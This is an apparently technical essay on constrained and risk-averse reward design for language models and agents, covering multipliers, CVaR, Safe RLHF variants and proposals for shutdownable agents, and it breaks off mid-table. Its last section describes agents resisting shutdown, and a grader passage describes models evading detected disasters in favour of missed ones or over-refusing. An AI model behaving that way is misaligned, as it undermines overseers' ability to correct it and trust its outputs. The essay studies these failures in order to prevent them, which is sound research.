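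In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley call the average of a function the "expected scalarised return" and the function of averages the "scalarised expected return". They note that an agent whose rewards are already combined into one number can optimize only the average of a function. Group rewards don't fully remove this limit. The expected value of any fixed score for a finite group of outputs is a polynomial in the output probabilities, but the minimum of two averages isn't, because it has a kink where they cross. No such score can therefore have that minimum as its expected value.

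For an agent that takes many steps, even the average of a function can be awkward to optimize. If the reward depends on whether a total reaches a threshold by the end of a run, the agent gets no reward until the run ends, which slows learning. The agent also has to track its running totals.

The same distinction matters for safety limits. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) aims to keep the cost of a language model's outputs within a threshold but, following earlier work, limits only the expected cost. If a dangerous answer costs 1 and the limit is 0.01, the model may give a dangerous answer once in a hundred tries on average. A limit on each output is easier to express as expected reward, since a large enough fixed penalty outweighs anything the model could gain by violating the limit. Limits on the tail of the cost distribution are a different kind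 of goal.

Agents can have a limit on the total cost of a run. Sootla and coauthors add the remaining allowance to the state and make the reward minus infinity once the agent exceeds the limit. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also keeps a tally of the cost, but changes the reward at each step by a bounded amount that depends on how the tally changes.

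### Adjusting the weights during training

Lagrange multipliers are weights that training adjusts until the constraints hold. Suppose a detailed answer has a helpfulness of 1 and a cost of 0.2, a cautious answer has a helpfulness of 0.4 and no cost, and the average cost may be at most 0.1. The best policy gives each answer half the time, for an average helpfulness of 0.7. The combined reward is

helpfulness − λ × (cost − 0.1),

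where λ, the multiplier, is never negative. After each round of training, the developer updates it:

new λ = λ + step size × (average cost − 0.1), or 0 if the result is negative.

So λ rises while the model is over the limit and falls while it is under. In this example, the two answers tie at λ = 3. Below 3, the best policy always gives the detailed answer, which breaks the limit, and above 3 it always gives the cautious answer, which leaves some of the allowance unused. If training finds the best policy in each round, the latest policy switches back and forth as λ crosses 3, and only the average of the policies approaches the even split.

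*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem for an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms, and should spend as much of the rest as possible in the corridor between them. When the requirements are added to the reward with weights, called multipliers, all policies score the same at the correct multipliers, and at any others the best policy breaks a requirement. The weighted problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one, but knowing the multipliers isn't enough to find the policy that solves the constrained problem.

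Their remedy is to keep adjusting the multipliers after training. The agent learns a policy that takes the current multipliers as input. During deployment, when the agent has spent too little time in a room, that room's multiplier rises, which sends the agent back there. The multipliers thus keep track of unmet requirements. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the agent meets every requirement with probability 1 and earns nearly the optimal reward. In a simulation with four regions and different time requirements, all 100 runs met the requirements. For a language model with many separate users, this method would require a running tally across all their conversations.

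### Half of the biographies about women

With a KL penalty, the right multiplier does determine the policy. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, used this to change how often a model writes about women. Their GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, wrote about women 7.4% of the time. They looked for the distribution closest to that model, in KL divergence, in which half of the biographies are about women.

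The solution maximizes a fixed reward of λ, the multiplier, for every biography of a woman, minus a KL penalty with β = 1. The share of women is 18% at λ = 1, 37% at λ = 2 and 62% at λ = 3. It reaches 50% at λ = 2.53, which multiplies the odds that a biography is of a woman rather than a man by 12.5.

Khalifa and colleagues estimate the multipliers by drawing texts from the original model, weighting each text by the exponential of its reward, and adjusting λ until the weighted frequencies match the targets. They then train a second model to imitate the resulting distribution. The calculation has an exact solution, but the second model did not fully match it and wrote about women only about 36% of the time. When they set targets of 40% each for science and art, science rose from 1.5% to about 20% and art from about 10% to 32%.

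Another experiment, on writing very positive text, used the target probability itself as an ordinary reward. The resulting model produced the same sentence in all 10,000 samples, because expected reward is highest when the model always gives the text with the highest target probability.

### Limits on expected harm

Later work applies multipliers to harm. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2024) learns a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm from separate human comparisons. It then trains the language model to maximize helpfulness minus λ times harm, while adjusting the multiplier λ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows that, with a KL penalty, the search over all policies reduces to a search for one number, λ. The best policy then follows from the usual formula, with the same weighted difference as the reward.

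A large network may not be able to represent that policy exactly, so developers often update the model and the multiplier together in small steps. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain why this can be unstable. Suppose one player changes x to raise x × y while the other changes y to lower it. If both move at once in steps of size α, they circle the solution, and each step multiplies their distance from it by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the distance doubles in about 140 steps. The KL penalty helps stabilize the policy updates, but the objective is still linear in the multiplier, so standard methods guarantee only that the average policy across steps converges.

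Developers deploy the last model from training rather than an average over all rounds, so Li and colleagues designed their method to make the last policy converge. In each round, they predict the next policy and multipliers and use the predictions to correct the actual update. They prove that the last policy converges to the optimum if training can choose any distribution. For neural networks, they prove only that it gets close, with an error that depends on the network's limits and sampling noise.

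### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary reward models average over groups before training starts. If 80% of raters prefer A to B nine times out of ten, and the other 20% prefer it one time in ten, the pooled data show A winning 74% of comparisons. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a policy trained on one pooled reward must fall short of what is best for a minority. The lower bound on this shortfall grows as the minority's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks.

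The alternative fits a separate reward model for each group. If the raters' groups are unknown, the algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits the models, and repeats. Each round of reinforcement learning then finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains on that group's reward, with a KL penalty. This is a derivative reward, since the minimum across groups can rise only if that group's average rises.

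In a small experiment, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive movie reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A GPT-2 model trained on the pooled reward wrote positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. The same reviews could satisfy both groups because their preferences were compatible.

The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three pairs of groups, with GPT-4 simulating the raters and judging the results. The table shows how often each group preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's:

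| Pair | Max-min: group A | Group B | Pooled, equal groups: A | B | Pooled, ten times as many A raters: A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% | 60.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5% | 56.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 55.6% | 55.9% | 52.6% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

With ten times as many A raters as B raters, pooled training left group B worse off than no training. But the max-min reward models learned from equal numbers of raters, so the fairer comparison is with pooled training on equal groups. Compared with that baseline, max-min training improved group B's win rate by 2 to 8 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. Group B gained in all three pairs, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

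Multipliers can handle this goal as well, because maximizing the minimum means finding the highest floor that every group's average can meet at once. Comparing the groups' scores is a more basic problem. Human comparisons determine only differences between scores, so adding 3 to every score from the experts changes none of their preferences. In the example, this shift moves the max-min optimum from an even split to always giving A, where both groups average 3, but it wouldn't change the optimum of a weighted sum. Max-min training therefore needs a common zero point for all groups, which comparisons alone can't supply.

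### Is a weighted sum enough?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximizing a single reward could produce general intelligence. They acknowledged that agents may have several objectives but wrote that one reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". According to Vamplew and colleagues, Sutton said in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

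Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that some optimal trade-offs do not maximize a weighted sum under any weights. The compromise answer D is an example if the model must always give the same answer. If the model may randomize, the even split gives both groups a higher average than D does, and under some weights the split ties for optimal. The objection is strongest where randomizing is unacceptable. Even there, a defender of single rewards can score each answer by how well it satisfies the less satisfied group, but that score is not a weighted sum.

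Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent with separate rewards can adapt faster when people's priorities change, and can explain which trade-off it made, for example by reporting that a detour took a few seconds longer but halved the risk of a collision. They add that in their work on side effects, some safe policies were much harder to find by tuning a single reward than by using several. They concede that multi-objective methods usually need more computation. A commenter on their forum post asked what the approach offers beyond splitting the reward into several channels, since people also have other ways to teach an AI system about human values. Vamplew and colleagues replied that the approach can include those too, for example by turning the output of a set of ethical rules into one of the rewards.

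Their main safety concern is an agent that pursues one simple reward without limit. Silver and colleagues had described an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects and might eventually build a corporation to collect more. Adding a penalty for harm fixes how many pebbles offset a given harm, so enough extra pebbles can justify any finite harm. Under a limit on harm, no number of extra pebbles justifies exceeding the limit.

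In a known and unchanging environment, the best policy under a limit can also be best under a well-chosen penalty, though other policies may tie with it. When conditions change, the penalty and the limit can lead to different policies. In the example with detailed and cautious answers, the two kinds of answer tie at λ = 3. If detailed answers later became slightly more useful, with a helpfulness of 1.2 instead of 1, a model retrained with the same penalty would always give them, and its average cost would be 0.2, twice the limit. Retraining with the limit would raise λ to 4 and keep the average cost at 0.1.

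## Avoiding rare disasters

A limit on average harm treats one accident that causes 100 units of harm the same as a hundred accidents that cause 1 unit each. Many designers would give up some average performance to make the worst outcomes rarer or milder. They can express this preference with a utility function, which changes the score of each outcome, or with a tail measure, which scores a policy by its worst outcomes. A utility function still gives an expected reward, but a tail measure generally doesn't.

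### Utility functions and tail averages

Skalse and Abate compare a policy that always earns 5 with one that earns 11 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5. If the designer replaces each total with its square root, the certain policy scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. The square root is a concave function of the total, but the goal is still linear in the probabilities of the totals, because each total has a fixed score.

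A grader who sees a whole run can give this reward at the end, but it generally can't be divided into rewards for single steps. If two steps earn 1 each, the first raises the square root of the total by 1 and the second by only 0.41, so the second step's reward would depend on the first. Skalse and Abate prove a general version for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two step-by-step rewards put all conceivable runs in the same order, the totals under one are the totals under the other multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. The exception is a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, so the state records the whole history. Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight because using it requires detailed knowledge of the environment. But a language model writing an answer is always in such an environment, since its state is the text so far.

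Some goals look nonlinear but are utility functions in disguise. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, choose among candidate answers when raters disagree. They pick the answer with the highest value of

−(1/β) × log E[exp(−βR)],

where R is a random rater's satisfaction and a larger β means more aversion to risk. The logarithm doesn't affect the order, so this is the same as maximizing the average of −exp(−βR), a fixed score for each rater's reaction.

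CVaR, the average score over the worst fraction α of cases, is a different kind of goal. Suppose an agent can do a job in two ways. Policy X runs a fast script. In 99% of runs it scores 1, but in the other 1% it corrupts a database and scores −50. Policy Y works slowly and always scores 0.4.

| Policy | Mean | 5% quantile | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.49 | 1 | −9.2 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
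| Average of the two values | 0.445 | 0.7 | −4.4 |
| Coin toss between X and Y | 0.445 | 0.4 | −4.64 |

The worst 5% of X's runs are the 1% that end in disaster and another 4% that succeed, so the CVaR is (0.01 × (−50) + 0.04 × 1)/0.05 = −9.2. A simpler definition, the average of all scores at or below the 5% quantile, would give 0.49, because the quantile is 1 and the average would therefore include every run. In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) extended CVaR to distributions like this one, where many runs can have exactly the same score.

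The quantile, which finance calls value at risk, doesn't register the disasters because they are rarer than 5%, but CVaR does. The coin toss between the two policies has a lower CVaR than the average of their CVaRs, as the convexity of this goal implies, so randomizing doesn't help. Finance papers also call CVaR convex, but there it means that splitting money between two investments can reduce the risk, since they rarely both fail at once. Tossing a coin to pick one investment doesn't reduce the risk in this way.

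Risk aversion matters only if the policy can't avoid the bad outcomes without giving up expected reward. If the three answers A, B and C score 1, 1 and −50, always giving A maximizes both the mean and CVaR at every level. The agent with the script does face this tradeoff, because it can't tell in advance which run will go wrong.

### Would a larger penalty be enough?

No set of fixed scores reproduces CVaR's ranking. If corrupting the database scored less than −59 instead of −50, Y would also have the higher mean, but this fixes only one comparison.

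Suppose 95% of requests are easy and both policies earn 10 on them, while the rest are like the original job. The worst 5% of cases are then exactly the harder requests, so CVaR equals the ordinary average on those requests. That average is 0.49 for X and 0.4 for Y, so CVaR now ranks X higher. Under any fixed scores, the easy requests add the same amount to both policies' averages, so a penalty large enough to put Y ahead on the original job would still put Y ahead here.

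This reversal violates the independence axiom. It also counts against CVaR, because a designer may see no reason why extra easy requests should make a corrupted database more acceptable. A utility function avoids that result. But CVaR has practical advantages. The fraction α is easy to interpret, and the ranking stays the same if we add a constant to all the scores or double them. Adding a constant can change the ranking under the square root, and doubling the scores can change it under the exponential utility.

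### The threshold method

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that turns CVaR into a family of ordinary rewards. For scores instead of financial losses, it is

CVaR = the largest value, over all thresholds η, of η − (1/α) × E[(η − R)₊].

Here R is the score, and (η − R)₊ is the shortfall below η, or 0 if the score is above η. As η increases, the first term grows at a rate of 1. The shortfall grows only for scores below η, so the second term, which is subtracted, grows at a rate equal to the share of scores below η, divided by α. The total therefore peaks when a fraction α of the scores lies below η, which makes η the α-quantile. The average shortfall is then α times the gap between η and the tail's average, so dividing it by α and subtracting the result from η gives the tail's average.

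For policy X, the best threshold is 1, which gives 1 − 20 × 0.01 × 51 = −9.2. For policy Y, the best threshold is 0.4, which also gives 0.4.

For a fixed threshold η, the expression is the expected value of a fixed reward, η − (η − r)₊/α for an output with score r. CVaR is the largest of these expected rewards over all η. This also explains the convexity, since the best threshold can be chosen separately for X and Y, while a mixture needs a single threshold for both.

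The policy and the threshold maximize the same quantity, so a developer can improve them in turn:

1. Sample outputs from the current policy and score them.
2. Set η to the α-quantile of the scores.
3. Replace each score r with η − (η − r)₊/α.
4. Train the policy on the new scores with any standard algorithm, then go back to step 1.

With exact estimates, no round lowers the CVaR, but the loop can get stuck. If it starts from X, η is 1, and Y's score of 0.4 becomes 1 − 20 × 0.6 = −11, while X averages −9.2, so training keeps X. Even a small shift toward Y lowers the CVaR, because it replaces some scores of 1 in the tail with scores of 0.4 and removes few disasters. If the loop instead starts with a threshold below about 0.91, it reaches Y. A developer should therefore try several starting thresholds.

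With a threshold of 0.4, a disaster scores about −1,008 under the new reward and every other outcome scores 0.4. Y then has the higher expected reward. In general, at the right threshold, every policy that maximizes the new reward also maximizes CVaR. Raising the penalty, as advised, can therefore produce a policy that maximizes CVaR, but the developer has to find the right threshold before writing the reward.

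In finance, getting stuck in a local optimum is less of a concern. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that the joint problem is convex when the loss is a convex function of the decision, as it is when choosing how much of a portfolio to put in each asset. They also show that if losses follow a normal distribution and the required return is binding, the portfolio with the lowest CVaR also has the lowest variance, so minimizing CVaR instead of variance changes nothing. CVaR is more useful for lopsided distributions like X's.

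*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar procedure around standard algorithms such as PPO. The procedure also allows limits on CVaR, each with its own threshold and multiplier. Its tail consists of single steps instead of whole runs. An agent that loses 1 on each of 50 steps has the same undiscounted total as one that loses 50 on a single step, but only the second has an extreme step.

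### Tasks with many steps

When the tail is defined over the total outcomes of whole runs, the best action can depend on what has already happened. In *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, Bäuerle and Ott show that the agent needs to track only one extra number, which is how much more cost it can incur before exceeding a threshold. After each step, the agent subtracts that step's cost from this number and, if future costs are discounted, divides the result by the discount factor. Adding the number to the state makes the task an ordinary decision problem for any given starting threshold. An outer search then finds the best starting threshold.

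Bäuerle and Ott give the example of a gambler who starts with a capital of 5 and plays five games, winning each with probability 0.8. The gambler can bet any whole amount up to the current capital. Betting everything each time maximizes the expected result, but it yields 160 about a third of the time and nothing otherwise. Bäuerle and Ott computed the best policies for different tails (the worst shares of runs) and simulated each 100,000 times. In the worst 51% of runs, the policy designed for that tail averaged 12.31, while betting everything each time left the gambler with 0. In the worst 19%, the best policy averaged 6.50, compared with 5 for never betting. For the worst 2.5%, it was best not to bet.

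The outer search can take a lot of computation, because testing each threshold means solving a whole decision problem, and in this small game the threshold could lie anywhere between 0 and 400. The function being minimized is also not convex in general, so a search may find only a local optimum.

Maximizing CVaR can also lead to inconsistent choices over time. Suppose an agent first receives 100 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise, then chooses between X and Y. At the start, the worst 5% of runs are those that begin with 0, so the best plan is to choose X after a 0, because X has the higher mean. But if the agent receives 0 and then recalculates the 5% CVaR of what remains, it prefers Y. Defenders of the independence axiom point to this kind of conflict between a plan and later choices.

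Bäuerle and Ott avoid the conflict by having the agent carry the remaining threshold forward instead of applying the same α again. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) builds the risk measure into the step-by-step planning equations, so later choices agree with earlier plans, but the goal is no longer the CVaR of the total. With two random steps and α = 5%, the agent considers the worst 5% of continuations after the worst 5% of first steps, or about one run in 400. The conflict between earlier plans and later choices doesn't arise for a language model that receives one score for a complete answer, if the whole answer counts as a single choice.

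### Too few disasters to learn from

Training can reduce only the kinds of disasters that appear in the sampled runs. If a developer draws 100 runs of policy X, there is a 37% chance that none contains a disaster. In that case, the estimated CVaR is 1, and X looks safer than Y. The developer needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster, or about 3 million if disasters happen once in a million runs.

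The threshold method also makes the updates noisy. At α = 5% and η = 1, a disaster's new score is −1,019 while a success scores 1, so a few samples dominate each update. Ido Greenberg and coauthors developed a method that samples difficult conditions more often. The developer must then give those samples less weight to estimate the tail of the original distribution.

Training only on a model's worst outputs is a problem when the model rarely succeeds on difficult prompts, because those outputs contain almost nothing worth reinforcing. Greenberg and coauthors therefore introduce risk aversion gradually, so that the model first learns from its successes.

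### Bad prompts and bad samples

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) uses this schedule in a method called RA-RLHF. The method starts from a model fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text. In each round, the model completes a batch of different prompts, and a fixed reward model scores the results. RA-RLHF trains on the whole batch at first, using PPO with a KL penalty, then gradually reduces the share it trains on to the lowest-scoring fraction α.

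Each batch mixes many prompts, so its lowest scores come mostly from difficult prompts. In the main task, GPT-2 had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, even when the opening was scathing. The table shows results for the most negative openings in this task and the most toxic openings in two other datasets. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Positive sentiment | Low toxicity, Jigsaw | Low toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts |
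|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| RA-RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

The sentiment scores varied considerably across three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 for ordinary training and 0.51 for RA-RLHF. The text became slightly less natural, as perplexity rose from 44.3 to 47.4. In a single run with the larger GPT-J model, the sentiment score improved from −1.51 to −1.11.

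These results show better average performance on difficult prompts, which is useful but different from making disasters rarer on ordinary prompts. The tails were also wide, since α ranged from 20% to 40% in the settings Chaudhary and colleagues compared. Work on tail risk is usually motivated by much rarer failures, such as those that happen one time in a thousand.

A tail over prompts and a tail over samples can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a model scores 1 on 99% of its answers and −50 on the rest. The disasters might be spread evenly over all prompts, or they might be concentrated on a few prompts where every answer is a disaster:

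| Where the disasters occur | Mean | CVaR over all answers | CVaR for each prompt, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of answers to every prompt | 0.49 | −9.2 | −9.2 |
| Every answer to 1% of prompts | 0.49 | −9.2 | 0.49 |

The pooled measure doesn't distinguish the two models. The per-prompt measure penalizes unpredictable answers, but it gives no extra weight to a prompt on which the model always fails.

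Pooling also requires scores to be comparable across prompts. The sentiment and toxicity classifiers use the same scale for every prompt. But scores learned only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt lack a common zero point, as the groups' scores do in max-min training. The pooled tail may therefore consist of answers to prompts whose scores happen to be low, rather than bad answers. A per-prompt CVaR avoids this problem because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change how policies rank.

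*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the per-prompt version. It trains one model that takes α as an input, so a medical service could choose a small α and a creative-writing tool a large one. A second, small network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and α. Each sampled answer that scores above the predicted threshold raises it by 1 unit, and each answer that scores below lowers it by 1/α − 1 units. These changes balance when a fraction α of the answers scores below the threshold. The policy trains on the threshold reward at the same time.

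They trained the model at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at the values in between. These are results for the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M on a safety task, where a higher score means less harm:

| Model | CVaR at α = 0.2 | CVaR at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with α in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| RA-RLHF trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| RA-RLHF trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
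| RA-RLHF trained at the tested α | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

A single model performed almost as well as models trained separately for each risk level, with about 1% more parameters. The small differences among the last three rows are within the variation between runs. On this task, the model trained for the worst 10% scored almost as well at α = 0.8 as the model trained at that level, so there was little reason to choose a less cautious setting. The gap was larger for movie reviews, where the model trained at α = 0.1 averaged 0.79 at α = 0.8, compared with 0.91 for the model trained at α = 0.8, though these scores also varied widely between runs.

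In theory, α matters here only because the KL penalty and imperfect training keep the model from always giving the best answer.

### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

Safe RLHF limits a model's average cost, so many very safe answers can offset a few terrible ones. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces this limit with a method called RAD, which compares the trained model's distribution of costs, pooled over prompts and samples, with a reference model's. Ideally, the trained model would achieve first-order stochastic dominance, meaning that its cost at every quantile, from best to worst, is no higher than the reference model's.

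Many pairs of distributions satisfy this condition in neither direction, so RAD measures how far the model has improved. Let Q(q) be the cost that a fraction q of answers doesn't exceed. The constraint is

the average over q of w(q) × (Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q))₊ ≥ κ,

where κ is the required improvement and the weights w(q) are the designer's choice. Equal weights correspond to the average cost, and weights only on the highest costs correspond to CVaR. Other weights rise gradually toward the worst costs. The developer estimates the quantiles from samples and adjusts a multiplier until the constraint holds.

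The constraint counts improvements but not deterioration, so a model can satisfy it while making the tail much worse. With equal weights, lowering costs by 40 for half of the distribution would contribute 20, enough to meet a requirement of κ = 10, even if costs in the worst 5% rose by 100. Chittepu and colleagues state that an improvement of at least κ is guaranteed only if such reversals vanish, and report that they typically approach zero near the end of training.

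They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a dataset of harmful and harmless requests, with three runs per method. According to the cost model used in training, 55% of answers were safe after supervised fine-tuning, 93% after Safe RLHF and 97% after RAD with CVaR weights. With equal weights, RAD reached 92%, about the same as Safe RLHF, so the emphasis on the tail seems to matter. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail, as intended. According to the reward model, it was also less helpful than Safe RLHF, while versions with more gradual weights were about as helpful.

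### When the grader is wrong about the tail

A learned grader is also likely to have seen fewer examples of rare disasters than of other outcomes. If it gives every corrupted database a score of 1, policy X has a measured CVaR of 1 at every α, and making the objective more risk-averse won't help. If it detects half of the disasters, X's measured CVaR is −4.1. Training could then raise this to 1 by replacing the disasters that the grader detects with ones that it misses, without reducing the harm.

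CVaR also magnifies false alarms. Suppose the grader wrongly gives −50 to 1% of policy Y's harmless runs. Y's mean falls by about 0.5, but its 5% CVaR falls by about 10, to −9.68, so Y looks even worse than X. In general, a mistaken low score in the tail affects CVaR 1/α times as much as it affects the mean. A model trained on such scores may learn to avoid harmless content that the grader scores low, for example by refusing too many requests.

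Independent tests support tail training less strongly than the graders used in training do. Chittepu and colleagues also tested their models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The CVaR version of RAD was less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Weights that rose gradually gave a clearer advantage, with one version winning 30% of comparisons and losing 21%. Liu and colleagues had a separate language model judge their small model's answers. On the safety task, the judge preferred these answers to those of the best of the five fixed-risk models in most comparisons, but slightly preferred answers from models trained at exactly the tested risk level. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training on a learned score can produce superficial improvements,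 and they recommend human evaluation.

Using several graders can help if they make different mistakes. Zou and colleagues extend their method to several graders and give more weight to those that give lower scores. A panel of raters is usually unavailable when the system is in use, so they estimate disagreement from how much a reward model's scores change under small perturbations. This can detect unstable scores, but a disaster will still pass if its score is high and stable.

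## Agents trained to choose at random so that they do not resist shutdown

If a grader misses dangerous behavior, people can still limit the damage by shutting the agent down. But an agent can usually achieve more of its goals if it keeps running, so it may try to prevent shutdown. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to choose at random between shorter and longer runs, so that they have no reason to delay shutdown. The proposal is a backup in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals.

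The central condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a complete history of states and actions, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories with the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behavior, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

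A POST agent chooses at random between a short history and a long one. It still does so when the long history is improved, although it prefers the improved long history to the original. No scores can represent these preferences, because if the original long history scored 5 and the improved one 5.1, the short history would have to score both 5 and 5.1. The agent's preferences therefore violate the completeness axiom. An agent that scored the short history at 5 would prefer the improved long history to it and might resist shutdown.

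### From random choice to accepting shutdown

An agent that chooses lengths at random might seem likely to resist shutdown about half the time. Thornley replies that outside training, no action settles when shutdown will happen. A competent agent gives every possible shutdown time some probability whatever it does, so resisting only changes the probabilities. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The agent has preferences only between lotteries with the same set of possible lengths. Developers can train this directly, and Thornley also derives it from POST and three conditions that competent agents should satisfy.
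2. An agent that lacks a preference between several outcomes won't pay to shift probability among them. If an ice cream shop spins a wheel to pick your flavor and you have no preference among the flavors, you won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel.
3. The agent therefore never pays to make one shutdown time more likely than another. Thornley calls such an agent neutral.
4. Resisting shutdown nearly always costs time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal.
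5. The agent never picks an option when it prefers another available one, so it doesn't resist.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about making paperclips:

| Action | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the expected total number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at both times, so it allows shutdown.

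Step 4 has exceptions. The agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. Thornley considers such accidents manageable if there are several ways to shut the agent down. An agent that resists and survives might also conclude that it is powerful, and so expect 10 paperclips instead of 2 after a late shutdown. Resisting is then better in the late-shutdown column and worse in the other, so step 3 no longer settles the choice. Thornley answers that surviving after almost no effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In the example, that effort raises the chance of a late shutdown only from 10% to 10.01%.

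### Neutrality and Usefulness

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, measure the two halves of POST separately. Neutrality, as a score, is the entropy of the lengths that the agent chooses, in bits. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one, 0.72 for an 80–20 split and 1 for an even split. Usefulness is

the sum over lengths of P(length) × (average coins collected at that length / most coins possible at that length).

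In the main example, an agent moves around a small grid and collects coins. A run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. An agent that always presses the button and collects the coin worth 3 has a Usefulness of 1 and a Neutrality of 0. An agent that presses the button half the time and always takes the best coin within reach scores 1 on both.

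No fixed reward for individual histories can single out the second agent, because any such reward either favors one length or makes every split between lengths equally good. For the same reason, no fixed reward can single out an even split between answers A and B.

### The DReST reward

The solution by Thornley and colleagues is to reward a series of runs in the same environment. Their Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST) pays less for a length each time the agent has already chosen it. In run i of the series, the reward is

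λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

N is the number of earlier runs of the same length in the series, and k is the number of available lengths. c is the value of the coins the agent collected, and m is the maximum it could have collected at that length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Take a series of two runs with two possible lengths and λ = 0.9, and suppose the agent always collects the best coins. The first run pays 1. The second pays 0.9^0.5 = 0.949 if it has the same length as the first, and 0.9^(−0.5) = 1.054 if it doesn't. Always choosing the same length therefore earns 1.949, while an even split earns 2.001 on average. If the agent chooses the long run with probability p, the expected total is about

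1.949 + 0.105 × 2p(1 − p).

The second term is proportional to the chance that two draws differ, which is highest at p = 0.5, so the objective is a fixed reward on pairs of runs. An agent that remembered its first run could alternate and earn 2.054 every time. The developer therefore has to make the runs look identical and prevent the agent from remembering earlier ones.

Thornley and colleagues state a theorem that, for any series of at least two runs, the policies with the highest expected reward have the highest possible Usefulness and Neutrality. This isn't always true for long series. With λ = 0.9 and 64 runs, the settings of their first experiment, an even split between the two lengths has an average reward of 66.9, but a 70–30 split averages 67.6 because choosing the rarer length sometimes gives a very large reward late in the series. With 32 runs, the even split averages 32.7 and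 the 70–30 split 30.6. Training can still settle on an even split in the longer series if the developer reinforces each run only with its own reward, since the less common length then has a higher average reward.

### Experiments in gridworlds

In that first experiment, each agent learned its own table of action probabilities for a single grid. Ten agents trained with DReST averaged 0.99 on Neutrality and 0.90 on Usefulness, compared with 0.20 and 0.94 for ten agents trained with an ordinary reward for coins. The DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the others, although they had to learn two things at once.

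A developer may not know m, the best possible result at each length. Thornley and colleagues therefore left m out of the formula in another grid, where the coin at one length was worth 1 and the value of the coin at the other length varied. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, so a rough estimate of m may be enough.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether the behavior carries over to unfamiliar grids. They trained neural networks on 976 grids, chose the settings with another 96, and tested the agents on 200 new ones. Each DReST series had 32 runs. The table gives averages over five training runs of 100 million steps each, for two standard algorithms:

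| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
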